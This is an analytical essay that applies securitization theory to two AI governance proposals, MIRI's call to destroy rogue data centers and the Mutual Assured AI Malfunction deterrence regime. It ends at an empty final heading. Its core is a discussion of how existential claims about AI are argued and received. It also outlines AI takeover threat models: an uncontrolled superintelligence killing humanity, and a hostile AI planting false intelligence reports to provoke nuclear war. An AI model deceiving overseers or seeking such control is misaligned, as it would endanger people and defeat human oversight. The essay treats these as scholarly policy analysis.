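# Securitization theory and the casting of AI projects as existential threats

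## What does it mean to securitize something?

Securitization theory is an account, from the academic field of international relations, of how people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. The scholars who developed it worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute in the 1980s and 1990s, and the field knows them as the Copenhagen School. They argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and an audience accepts extraordinary measures against it. Securitization is their name for that process. (Finance has an unrelated use of the word, for bundling loans into assets that investors can trade.)

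Two proposals about artificial intelligence (AI) are new cases for securitization theory. Under one, states would be willing to destroy data centers, the large computing sites where companies train AI models, if those sites broke an international ban on advanced AI. Under the other, rival powers would threaten to sabotage each other's most destabilizing AI projects. Both rest on the claim that a computing project endangers the survival of a state or of humanity, and that this danger permits acts governments would otherwise condemn.

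Securitization theory grew out of a dispute over what the study of security should cover. As the Cold War ended, some scholars wanted to limit the field to military force, while others wanted to add poverty, migration, environmental damage and state collapse. According to Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, Ole Wæver, one of the Copenhagen researchers, saw merit in looking beyond the military but thought that those who wanted to widen the field had no idea where to stop. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver (1995) complained that if security covers every human need, the word becomes a synonym for everything that is politically good. He asked the narrower question of what makes something a security problem.

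### From speech act to "security"

Ole Wæver based his answer on the philosophy of language. In the lectures published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin described sentences that perform an action instead of describing something. A groom who says "I do" at the altar is getting married, and someone who writes "I give and bequeath my watch to my brother" in a will is leaving him the watch. Such sentences are neither true nor false, but they can misfire. A passer-by who smashes a bottle against a hull and shouts out a name has not named the ship, because he has no authority to name it.

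An utterance that performs an action in this way is a speech act. Austin distinguished the words themselves (the locution) from what the speaker does in saying them (the illocution) and from their effect on whoever hears them (the perlocution). If a farmer tells a hiker "There is a bull in that field," the sentence is the locution and the warning is the illocution. If the hiker then takes the long way round, that is the perlocution, which the farmer cannot guarantee.

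Wæver treated saying "security" as an act, like betting, promising or naming a ship. In his view, a state representative who calls a development a security problem is moving it into a special category and claiming "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it", rather than reporting a fact about it. In a 1989 working paper, he had described the act as partly a threat and partly a kind of promise, since the state now has more at stake in the issue.

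A problem does not have to be military to become a security problem, because the category depends on the claim and the kind of response it allows. More security is also not always better. Wæver noted that "security" and "insecurity" are not opposites, because people face a security problem in both cases, and the only difference is whether anyone has a response to it. Where there is no such problem, nobody talks about security. He therefore preferred, as a rule, to move issues back into ordinary politics, which he called desecuritization.

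The third consequence is that rulers can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it, and Wæver saw no easy way to prevent that. He wrote that something is by definition a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", and he quoted Thomas Hobbes, who made the sovereign the judge of both the means of peace and the hindrances to it. Wæver's main example was communist Eastern Europe, where governments had tied "order" so closely to the survival of the system that they could treat almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger.

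The same example shows how the act can fail. A government that invokes security risks losing some of its authority if it cannot back up the claim. In Wæver's account, the regimes collapsed from the center outward in 1989. Party elites had stopped believing their own story, and when the crisis came, nobody wanted to be the one to call for order. Wæver was explicit that the speaker must also have the means to block the development it calls a threat, such as an army that can resist an invader or a police force that will obey.

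### The framework of 1998

In Wæver's early version, securitization depends almost entirely on the speaker. *Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives a fuller theory, which combines the speech act with Buzan's five sectors of security (military, environmental, economic, societal and political) and makes securitization also depend on whether the audience accepts the speaker's claim.

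Securitization theory places public issues on a scale. A non-politicized issue is one that the state does not deal with and nobody publicly argues about. A politicized issue belongs to public policy, so governments make decisions about it, spend money on it and answer for it in debate. A securitized issue is one that people accept as a threat to survival, so urgent that it justifies action outside normal political procedure. Issues can move in either direction, and their place on the scale need not match the harm they do. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introductory essay, compares road accidents with terrorism. Traffic kills far more people each year, yet since September 11, 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war.

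The referent object is whatever the speaker says is in danger and has, in the book's phrase, "a legitimate claim to survival". Wæver argued in 1995 that the concept of security refers to the state and that talk of individual or global security had no tradition behind it. The broader 1998 framework allows the referent object to be a state's sovereignty, a national economy, a religious community or an animal species, and later work on macrosecuritization extends the list to civilizations and humanity as a whole.

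The securitizing actor is the person or body that makes the claim. This is usually a political leader or government, though Buzan and his co-authors also list bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. The audience is whoever the actor has to convince, such as a parliament, an electorate, a group of generals or an allied government. Who belongs to the audience in a given case is one of the theory's longest-running disputes. Emergency measures are acts that break the rules normally binding the actor, and that the actor justifies by pointing to the threat.

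The remaining role is the functional actor, who influences decisions in a sector without making the claim or being the thing in danger. Examples are arms manufacturers in the military sector and polluting firms in the environmental one. This category is the weakest part of the framework. In *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, Rita Floyd of the University of Birmingham, one of the theory's closest critics, went through the book's examples and found that nearly all of them already had another role. Arms makers press governments to securitize, armies carry out the emergency measures, and polluting companies are the source of the threat. Buzan told her in 2018 that he and his colleagues had pulled the term out of the air. She would keep the term for people who oppose or endorse a securitization on behalf of others, which is a distinct role.

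### The form of the claim

A securitizing move is an attempt to securitize something by claiming that it threatens survival, before any audience has accepted the claim. Such claims follow a recognizable plot, and those missing part of it tend to fall back into ordinary politics.

Securitization begins with an existential threat. Wæver meant a threat to the state's survival as a sovereign unit, since a state can lose its sovereignty and still keep its people and buildings. His test was whether the challenge decides if the state "is to be or not to be". Such a threat outranks all others, because a state that loses its sovereignty will have no say over schools, pensions or anything else.

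Next, the speaker claims that there is a point of no return, after which action will be useless. A contributor to E-International Relations gives the formula as "if we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant". Much of the argument's force comes from this deadline, which lets the speaker present patience as a risk and hearings, negotiations and further studies as ways of losing.

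A securitizing claim ends with a way out, a measure that would avert the disaster if people allowed it. Without such a measure, the speaker has only predicted a danger. The way out connects the threat to a particular breach of the rules. A sceptic can dispute it separately, accepting the danger and the deadline but arguing that the proposed measure would not work or that a milder one would.

An audience can still reject a well-formed claim. Buzan and his co-authors name three facilitating conditions that make acceptance more likely. The first is the claim's form, the plot just described. The second is the speaker's standing with the audience. The third is the nature of the alleged threat, since tanks on the border are easier to present as deadly than a trend in a table. None of the three guarantees acceptance. Stritzel (2007) treats facilitating conditions as one of the two central concepts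 on which the Copenhagen School built its theory, and finds the construction often too vague and in places inconsistent.

### A move, an acceptance, a measure

Someone who says that a government "securitized" migration may mean that ministers called migration an existential threat, that the public or parliament agreed, or that officials then did things the ordinary rules forbid. Much confusion in the literature comes from switching between these three meanings.

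For Buzan and his co-authors, presenting something as an existential threat is only a securitizing move, and "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". They are less clear about whether securitization also requires emergency measures. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, compares the conflicting passages. On one page, Buzan and his co-authors do not require that anyone adopt an emergency measure; the threat has to be argued and gain enough resonance to make such measures legitimate. On the next page, a successful securitization has three components: existential threats, emergency action and "effects on interunit relations by breaking free of rules", meaning that the breach must alter how the actor deals with other states or groups. A few pages later, they say that the audience decides whether the attempt succeeds. Floyd reconciles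 the passages by supposing that an issue is securitized once the audience accepts the claim, but the securitization is successful only once extraordinary measures follow.

Her reading is ingenious, but acceptance is more likely to be the book's test. Two of the three passages support it, as does a 2003 definition by Buzan and Wæver, quoted by Stritzel, in which securitization serves to "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures". Such a call need not lead to any measures. Scholars who want a stricter test can still fairly cite the sentence about three components.

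Acceptance is hard for researchers to observe. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, point out that the 1998 book gives no way of measuring "resonance". They mention a study of trafficking in Central Asia that treated policy change as the sign of acceptance, but object that policies change by degrees, so the researcher must still decide how much change is enough.

According to Floyd, Mark Salter proposed a firmer marker of securitization. The audience must accept both the threat and the remedy, and the securitizing actor must receive new or emergency powers; continuing existing policy does not count. Floyd objects that a government might have wanted the new powers anyway, so gaining them proves nothing about the threat. Her deeper objection applies to the Copenhagen School as well. If security is whatever political actors make of it, as the 1998 book suggests,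 scholars should not rule that an actor who sincerely believes he is doing security policy has failed because his measures were too ordinary. Ordinary measures are common; studies of migration, climate policy, HIV/AIDS and European border control all describe governments that spoke of threats and then worked through routine legislation and administration.

Floyd's own test therefore drops both the extraordinary measures and the approving audience. Securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, the actor or someone under the actor's orders then changes behavior, and the actor justifies the change by the threat. Rataj's (2022) master's thesis, *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, takes up Paul Roe's objection that Floyd makes securitization hard to tell from ordinary politicization by locating it in its outcome. Wæver had put a similar question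 to another revisionist, Jef Huysmans. He asked how Huysmans could know that new practices that lacked security's distinctive form were security at all, if that form is what allows an observer to recognize it.

The definitions give different results if, for example, a government tells parliament that foreign trawlers threaten the nation's survival and parliament votes it the power to seize them, but no trawler is ever seized. The issue is securitized by the test of acceptance, but it is not a success under the three-component definition, because nobody took emergency action. Salter would count the new power as enough. Floyd probably would not, because nobody under the government's orders has changed what they do. The dispute over routine measures matters less for an air strike on another country's territory, which is exceptional by any definition, but it is still an open question whether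 an audience accepted the claim behind the strike.

### A power plant and a missile

Suppose smoke from a coal-fired plant just across the border kills ten people a year in the country downwind, and one night a missile from the same neighbor kills five. The plant kills twice as many people that year and will kill ten more the next, but most governments would call a cabinet meeting about the missile and only send the neighbor a letter about the plant.

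The form of the claim explains part of this. A minister who speaks about the missile hardly needs to mention the number five. The alleged threat to survival is that a foreign power can kill inside the country whenever it likes and the state cannot stop it. The point of no return is the next launch, and the way out is to destroy the launcher before then. The smoke doesn't fit this form. Its victims show up as a statistical excess in hospital records, next year will look like this year, and the obvious remedies (filters, compensation, an agreement to buy cleaner electricity) are matters of ordinary diplomacy.

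The speaker's standing also matters. The public expects generals and defense ministers to speak on matters of survival, and these officials will talk about the missile. Cabinets consult epidemiologists, the experts on the smoke, about health budgets but seldom about war.

Wæver's discussion of environmental security bears directly on the nature of the threat in the AI case. He took from Buzan the observation that environmental harm is generally unintentional. Wæver wrote that this makes the harm no less serious but takes it out of the realm of will, whereas security has traditionally been about one will trying to override another. The operator of a power plant is not trying to kill the neighbors, as someone firing a missile might be. Buzan adds that military threats, unlike pollution, have tended to come swiftly and to provoke outrage at unfair play.

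These conditions make acceptance more likely, but a determined government could attempt to securitize an issue even when they are unfavorable. Suppose it announces that the neighbor will open six more plants by spring, that the border provinces will then be uninhabitable for a generation, and that only an air strike before the plants start operating can save the nation. That claim has every element of a securitizing move. If parliament rejects it, the government has made only the move. If parliament authorizes the strike, the issue is securitized by the test of acceptance, even if the aircraft never take off. If the government bombs the plants after parliament has refused, it has taken an emergency measure without its audience's acceptance, which on the 1998 account is a breach of the rules that securitization has not made legitimate.

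The missile need not be securitized. The neighbor may say that it was a test that went astray, apologize and pay the families. The government may decide to believe this and leave the matter to lawyers, even though the same five people are dead.

An AI project is a commercial facility, like an industrial plant, but a rival may see it as a tool of someone's intentions, like a missile. Training the largest models takes many specialized chips, housed together in large, fixed sites with heavy power supplies and identifiable owners. Anyone who wants to present such a project as a threat to survival can therefore say where it is and who owns it, and can propose destroying it as the solution.

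## What does the call to destroy rogue data centers claim, and for whom?

Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a proposal in March 2023 in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for the American magazine TIME. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He was responding to an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak among others, that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Yudkowsky did not sign it. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported that he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He asked governments to end large-scale AI training everywhere and to be ready to bomb a data center if a country outside the agreement built one.

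### The parts of the claim

Yudkowsky's argument has all the parts of a securitizing move, though he does not use the vocabulary of securitization. Its referent object is humanity. He wrote that if anyone builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects every human being and "all biological life on Earth" to die. Americans and Chinese would die together, and he thought politicians would act only once they realized that their own children would die too.

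The threat is any large training run and, with it, any large cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips companies use to train AI. He allowed no exception for governments or militaries. He was tempted to exempt AI trained only on biology problems, without text from the internet and never to the point where it could talk or plan, but he would have dropped the exemption as soon as it complicated the ban.

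In Yudkowsky's view, an owner's good intentions make no difference, because the technology "can have no true owner". Unlike the pollution that Wæver discussed, the threat Yudkowsky describes involves a hostile will, but that will belongs to the machine. The data center's owners would die with everyone else, so on this account destroying the site protects them too.

For Yudkowsky, the point of no return is extinction. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he argued that the first failure with superhuman AI would kill the people who might have learned from it. This point has no set date, and he thought that making such AI safe could easily take thirty years, so the emergency would last for decades. A government that warns of an invasion, by contrast, can tell its citizens when the danger has passed.

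The call proposes an indefinite, worldwide moratorium as the way out. States would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, lowering the cap as training methods improve. They would immediately sign agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad.

The emergency measure in this plan applies to states that stay out of it. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated" and "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. Bombing a country that has attacked nobody would break one of the most basic rules between states.

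### Whose data center is rogue?

Yudkowsky calls a data center rogue only because "a country outside the agreement" is building it. He is not referring to an AI that escapes its operators' control, the usual meaning of AI "going rogue". One early reader thought the phrase referred to a reckless private group or a terrorist cell. Another answered that such a group, unless it worked from a ship in international waters, would be inside some state's borders, and that bombing it would be a serious incursion on that state.

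The builder's motive does not matter either. A critic in the effective altruism movement imagined Uganda training an AI to find a cure for a disease. In this scenario, countries that had no treaty with Uganda would order it to stop and bomb it if it refused. The example only works if the training run is large, because a small medical model might well fit under the cap. But Yudkowsky was prepared to drop his exception for biology, so he would presumably have accepted this consequence.

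The label "rogue" also depends on an agreement that does not exist. If such an agreement came into force, a data center could become rogue because its government had refused to sign, even if nothing at the site had changed. Whoever writes the terms therefore decides which sites count as threats.

### Keeping the nation out of it

Yudkowsky told governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests" and called anyone who talks of arms races a fool. He wanted China to see that if the United States stopped first, it was trying to prevent a catastrophe rather than gain an advantage. In the theory's terms, he was fixing humanity as the referent object and asking other speakers not to change it. Claims on behalf of all humanity have a poor record, partly because speakers so easily turn them back into claims about their own nation.

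Members of the coalition might accept the call to destroy rogue data centers. A government that has closed its own largest data centers has shown that it is sincere, and its allies can verify the closures. The country under attack is in a different position because it has rejected the coalition's account of the danger. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, the most hostile of the early press reports, called the framing absurd. The article noted that the Pentagon had shot down a Chinese balloon over the United States, and called it hard to imagine China striking a data center in San Antonio without meeting the full force of the American military.

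The example only partly fits, because Yudkowsky's plan needs the United States and China on the same side, but it applies well enough to any other strong state that stays out. That state's leaders would only have to tell their public that foreign aircraft were coming to destroy a building on national soil. By the Copenhagen School's facilitating conditions, this claim should succeed easily. It has a familiar form, presidents and generals have the standing to make it, and the bombers are visible. An airstrike made in humanity's name would let the targeted state make a securitizing move of its own, with the state as referent object.

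Yudkowsky's later defense of the article also returned to national interests. He wrote that if Britain, the United States and China came to believe that large training runs might annihilate their own populations and all of humanity, they would not think it in their interests to let Russia build a large GPU cluster, even if Russia were certain to answer its destruction with nuclear weapons. He added that they should announce this well in advance even if the belief were false, since unclear warnings had helped to start both world wars. Here he came close to Wæver, because the argument depends on what the three states believe and have declared, whether or not the cluster is really dangerous.

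### The nuclear charge

Many readers thought Yudkowsky wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Vice reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke" them. He denied this on Twitter and said the taboo on the first use of nuclear weapons still made sense to him. He wanted the coalition to destroy the rogue data center with conventional weapons, even if the country had nuclear arms and threatened to use them. He accepted the risk that the other side would start a nuclear exchange.

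His wording supports him. Being willing to risk a nuclear exchange is different from being willing to start one, and the only kind of attack he named was an airstrike. Vice had a stronger argument when it said that an airstrike by one nuclear power on another would start a war.

The critic who gave the Ugandan example made the fullest version of the charge, asking readers to suppose that Xi Jinping gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China would bomb Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply below one percent. American officials would suspect a bluff and expect any concession to invite more ultimatums, from China and from others who had seen the tactic work. They would probably speed up AI research and hide their data centers. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or start a war. A nuclear-armed country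 that refused to join a multilateral treaty would reason the same way if the treaty's members threatened it.

The critic also argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could spend billions or trillions of dollars on making AI safe, and could cut a holdout off from chips and the internet. That would reduce the danger and weaken the case for a strike. Yudkowsky's proposal also relies on what "intelligence says", and the critic pointed out that intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. A hostile AI that wanted a nuclear war might only have to plant false reports of a hidden cluster.

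Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was describing how states enforce a treaty. They argued that a country that openly built biological weapons might also face military force, but only after diplomacy and sanctions had failed. Yudkowsky himself argued that laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that a writer who proposes them should admit it. He distinguished this lawful force from violence by individuals, which he did not endorse.

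The reply works for a country that signs the agreement and then cheats, but it is much weaker for one that never signed, because that country has broken no promise. Other participants noted that most treaties rely on sanctions or on the threat that the other side will stop complying too. A commenter under a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that authorizes force against an outsider unless the outsider attacks first. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The commenter thought Israel had been right to bomb it but had acted unlawfully and without the backing of any treaty. Another participant pointed out that both there and in Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria, a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

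Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and he called an alliance that threatens to strike outsiders "extraordinary".

The remaining disagreement is mostly about probabilities. Suppose a strike carries a one in ten chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. The expected loss is a twentieth of the world's population. Counting only living people, the strike is worth that risk only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a smaller reduction. For Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is close to certain if AI training continues, a strike easily meets that threshold. Someone who puts the total danger from AI at ten percent, spread over many projects and many years, will rarely find a single data center whose destruction would meet it. If the builders start again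 underground, the strike has only delayed the danger. The critic accepted that the plan might make sense for someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs, but argued that most people do not share them.

### From article to draft treaty

The claim reached a wider public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares (2025). The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. According to a review on the site Prometheus Root, it proposes a moratorium on large-scale training, monitoring of GPUs and a willingness to back enforcement with military force. The reviewer thought these proposals followed from the book's premises but complained that they get a chapter while the analysis of the problem gets half the book.

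The book's website gives the details in MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The treaty's twelfth article covers authorized sabotage and force, which it calls "Protective Actions". The article reappears almost word for word in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a longer November 2025 draft by MIRI's Technical Governance Team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

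Under Article XII, a member state may act against signatories and non-signatories if it has credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence or are about to start. It may sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize chips or take "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". The drafters call these measures a last resort, and want sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council to come first. That order does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception is wide because the text's opening paragraph justifies pre-emption by the speed of the threat.

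The drafters also try to keep national interest out of the strike, as Yudkowsky had asked in 2023. The attacker may not annex territory or change the regime. It must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and must stop once the danger has ended. The other members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but the most likely target is a country that never signed and so has made no such promise.

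The legal basis is the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so the drafters make a securitizing move in legal form, arguing that the scale and speed of the threat may make it necessary to act first.

They cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Article XII refers only to the "escalatory nature" of Protective Actions and does not mention nuclear retaliation. A note to the website's draft compares a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. In 2023, Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a nuclear exchange.

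The drafts also define how small a project can be and still count as rogue. They ban training that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that, and by 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than ten times the limit. In the website's draft, anyone who trains above the limit without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so breaking the rule is treated as proof of the threat. A state that leaves the agreement must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be attacked if it later works toward superintelligence.

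The check on misuse became weaker between the two drafts. In the website's version, an executive council of fifteen states reviews each Protective Action and decides by majority vote. In the November version, the council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding against its own airstrike. Scher and colleagues say, fairly, that the new structure reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", but a government outside the agreement could easily see it as the two leading AI powers policing everyone else.

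MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restated the proposal in May. According to the *Summary*, the agreement acknowledges the right of states to carry out "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. Members need not enforce the ban on outsiders, but they must assist reasonable measures or at least not impede them.

The summary also presents the treaty as a way to avoid war. It argues that once states understand the danger, some may be moved to attack each other's projects even without a treaty, and that the agreement would give them inspections and a dispute procedure to use first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on a premise close to this one when it proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which the fear of sabotage by rivals holds each state back. The referent object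 has also changed, since Yudkowsky had told governments to leave national interests out of it and MIRI now describes superintelligence as a threat to "the national security of every state on Earth".

### How audiences took it

The TIME article drew attention at once, and a reporter soon brought it up at a White House press briefing. One sympathetic reader compared a clip of the briefing to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which officials refuse to take an approaching comet seriously.

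Much of the press focused on the airstrike. Data Center Dynamics, whose readers run data centers, reported that Yudkowsky thought "we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers". Business Insider called the article alarming, and Futurism summed up his solution as a shutdown "by any means necessary". Vice raised the most telling objection. Its writer argued that nuclear weapons exist and everyone has seen what they do, while Yudkowsky was "inventing a monster" and asking world leaders to fear it as much as he did. In the theory's terms, nuclear war had better facilitating conditions. Yudkowsky was asking people to accept a new threat to survival and to rank it above one they already accepted.

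Other readers took the danger seriously without accepting the remedy. One supporter of the article sent it to four friends who did not work on AI. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but favored drastically slowing development because experts feared that outcome. Another found the article overwrought but wanted safeguards. These reactions don't prove much about the public, but they show how someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still treat it as a matter for ordinary politics. Some people who shared Yudkowsky's worries feared that he had cost them credibility with everyone else.

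The book reached a more official audience. Jon Wolfsthal, a former national security adviser in the White House, endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and urged governments to take "collective and effective action". Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought its proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration. Neither mentioned airstrikes. According to MIRI, members of both houses of Congress have asked what legislation would help.

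Lawfare, a publication on national security law, judged the book's central thesis unproven. It left open how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen before the first superhuman system is built. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* attributed the blunt message to its intended audience. Moderates in the field speak cautiously to keep the trust of industry, universities and government, while MIRI hopes the public is tired of careful language and will respond to a plain warning.

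### Has the move succeeded?

Buzan and his co-authors would ask whether the audience accepted the claim. The most important audience here is the governments that could order a strike, and they have not accepted it. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development, and that the political will for their agreement did not exist. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that he did not expect anyone to adopt his policy. MIRI describes its treaty as a design for a world whose leaders have "woken up", and its staff have worked out the emergency measures in detail before any government has agreed that they are needed.

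The failure is even clearer by Salter's test, which also requires acceptance of the remedy and a gain in powers. Wolfsthal and Shanahan came some way toward accepting the threat, but they did not endorse the airstrikes, and neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI has gained any power to act on the claim.

Floyd's test is the easiest to meet, because it requires only that the actor or the actor's subordinates change their behavior and give the threat as the reason. Yudkowsky cannot order airstrikes, but the test, read literally, might count MIRI's own staff, who now write treaties because they believe superintelligence would kill everyone. Calling AI securitized because a nonprofit had drafted a document would be odd, which gives some support to Roe's complaint that Floyd makes securitization hard to tell from ordinary politics.

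## How does the mutual sabotage proposal turn a rival's AI project into a threat?

Yudkowsky asked governments to keep national rivalry out of the argument, but the case for MAIM starts from that rivalry. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They revised it in April. They want the great powers to deter each other from reckless AI projects, keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and go on competing in other ways. MAIM is the deterrence part, modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers hold back from attacking each other because the side attacked could still strike back.

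### Two routes to the same danger

Hendrycks and colleagues assume a world in which no authority stands above states, so each has to maintain its own power. A rival that races to build superintelligence can endanger a state in two ways. The rival may lose control of the AI, which would threaten every country, or it may keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else.

*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two degrees of dominance. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would end nuclear deterrence altogether. AI might make this possible by finding the submarines and mobile launchers that other states rely on to strike back, or by producing a missile shield that works. Superintelligence would speed up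 all such inventions at once, and the paper compares a country that had it alone to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that launched the paper ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), Hendrycks conceded that such a monopoly would probably require undermining mutual assured destruction, which he called "a high bar".

The two routes leave a rival government with little it can say in its own defense. If it announces that its AI is firmly under control, it eases the fear of an accident but increases the fear of domination. Only stopping the project or opening it to inspection would address both fears.

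Hendrycks and colleagues pass quickly over milder possibilities, such as a project that fails or produces a lead that other countries close within a year. They include one such case in a chart of possible outcomes of an American crash program to build superintelligence. In this case, the United States keeps control of its AI but never reaches superintelligence, and the balance of power hardly changes. Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation, and the attempt alone is enough to set off a crisis.

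The second route also widens the range of people who could accept the claim. Yudkowsky needs his audience to believe that nobody could control a superintelligent AI. A reader of the launch post saw it as a big selling point that MAIM only requires governments to believe superintelligence is possible. A general who regards runaway AI as science fiction can still worry about an enemy with perfect missile defenses.

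### The ladder and its safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage by intelligence agencies to find out what a rival is building. Covert sabotage comes next, followed by open cyberattacks on a data center or the systems that keep it running, and then kinetic attacks on the site or its power plants. The top rung is broader hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues include kinetic attacks even though they think them "likely unnecessary".

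They also argue that a determined builder could not easily escape sabotage. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get at it, and rivals could sabotage it during the long construction. A state should therefore expect to lose its project if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

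MAD needed upkeep, and they think MAIM would too. In 1972 the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses because a side that felt protected might be tempted to strike first. By analogy, AI powers would agree not to put their data centers in bunkers. They would tell each other in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, so that nobody mistook an attack on a training run for the start of a war. They would place large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and stop smugglers from supplying chips to regimes that threats might not deter. They would also improve their cyberattacks so that they needed missiles less.

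Another safeguard is to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. A data center that runs a consumer chatbot is not a bid for dominance, and states have reason to avoid attacking it by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections, in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. AI systems might one day examine a site's code and report only whether it was creating new destabilizing models, without revealing trade secrets. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades, and hope that verification would let AI development resume with less fear of attack. In securitization terms, such an inspection is a limited desecuritization, because states would again treat a site that passes as an ordinary business.

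### The claim in the theory's terms

The argument closely fits the plot of a securitizing move, although Hendrycks and colleagues took it from nuclear strategy. The referent object is the state and its survival. The threat is a rival's bid for dominance, and they write that a rival with vastly more powerful AI would be "a severe national security emergency". The point of no return is the moment the bid succeeds, so they expect states to be tempted to act "before their window closes". The way out is sabotage or the threat of it, either of which breaks the ordinary rules between states in peacetime.

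*Superintelligence Strategy* calls superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security". Wæver thought that no issue is inescapably a security matter, because someone has to make it one. The paper's introduction, however, treats the security framing as a choice, arguing that a national security lens is the "most effective framework" for AI's challenges. Readers can compare a framework with alternatives such as industrial regulation or a treaty, but calling the security framing inescapable makes that comparison seem unnecessary.

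Most securitizing moves present someone else's conduct as the danger. The case for MAIM applies to both sides, and the three Americans who make it spend much of it explaining how an American project would look from Beijing. In the launch post, Hendrycks advised Washington against an "AI Manhattan Project" because rivals would soon be fully aware of the "existential threat" it posed to them, whether or not the Americans kept control of their AI. A Chinese official could quote this warning to justify sabotage.

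### A change of wording

The executive summary of the first edition said that states seeking to secure their survival "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The April revision changed this to say that states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence".

The change from sabotage to threatening sabotage replaces an emergency measure with a warning that a state might take one. Under the first wording, a working MAIM regime could consist of a long series of wrecked training runs, but under the second it would have few or none, because nobody would start projects that would provoke sabotage. The change from "competing" to "destabilizing" narrows the set of targets, because any ambitious foreign laboratory is a competitor but only some are destabilizing, and somebody has to decide which ones are.

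The new wording makes the sentence consistent with deterrence, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not change the rest of the text to match. The abstract of the revised edition still defines MAIM as a regime in which a bid for dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals", and the chapter on deterrence still predicts that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". They could hardly have removed the act of sabotage altogether, because threatening it deters rivals only if states would carry it out.

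### Does MAIM already exist?

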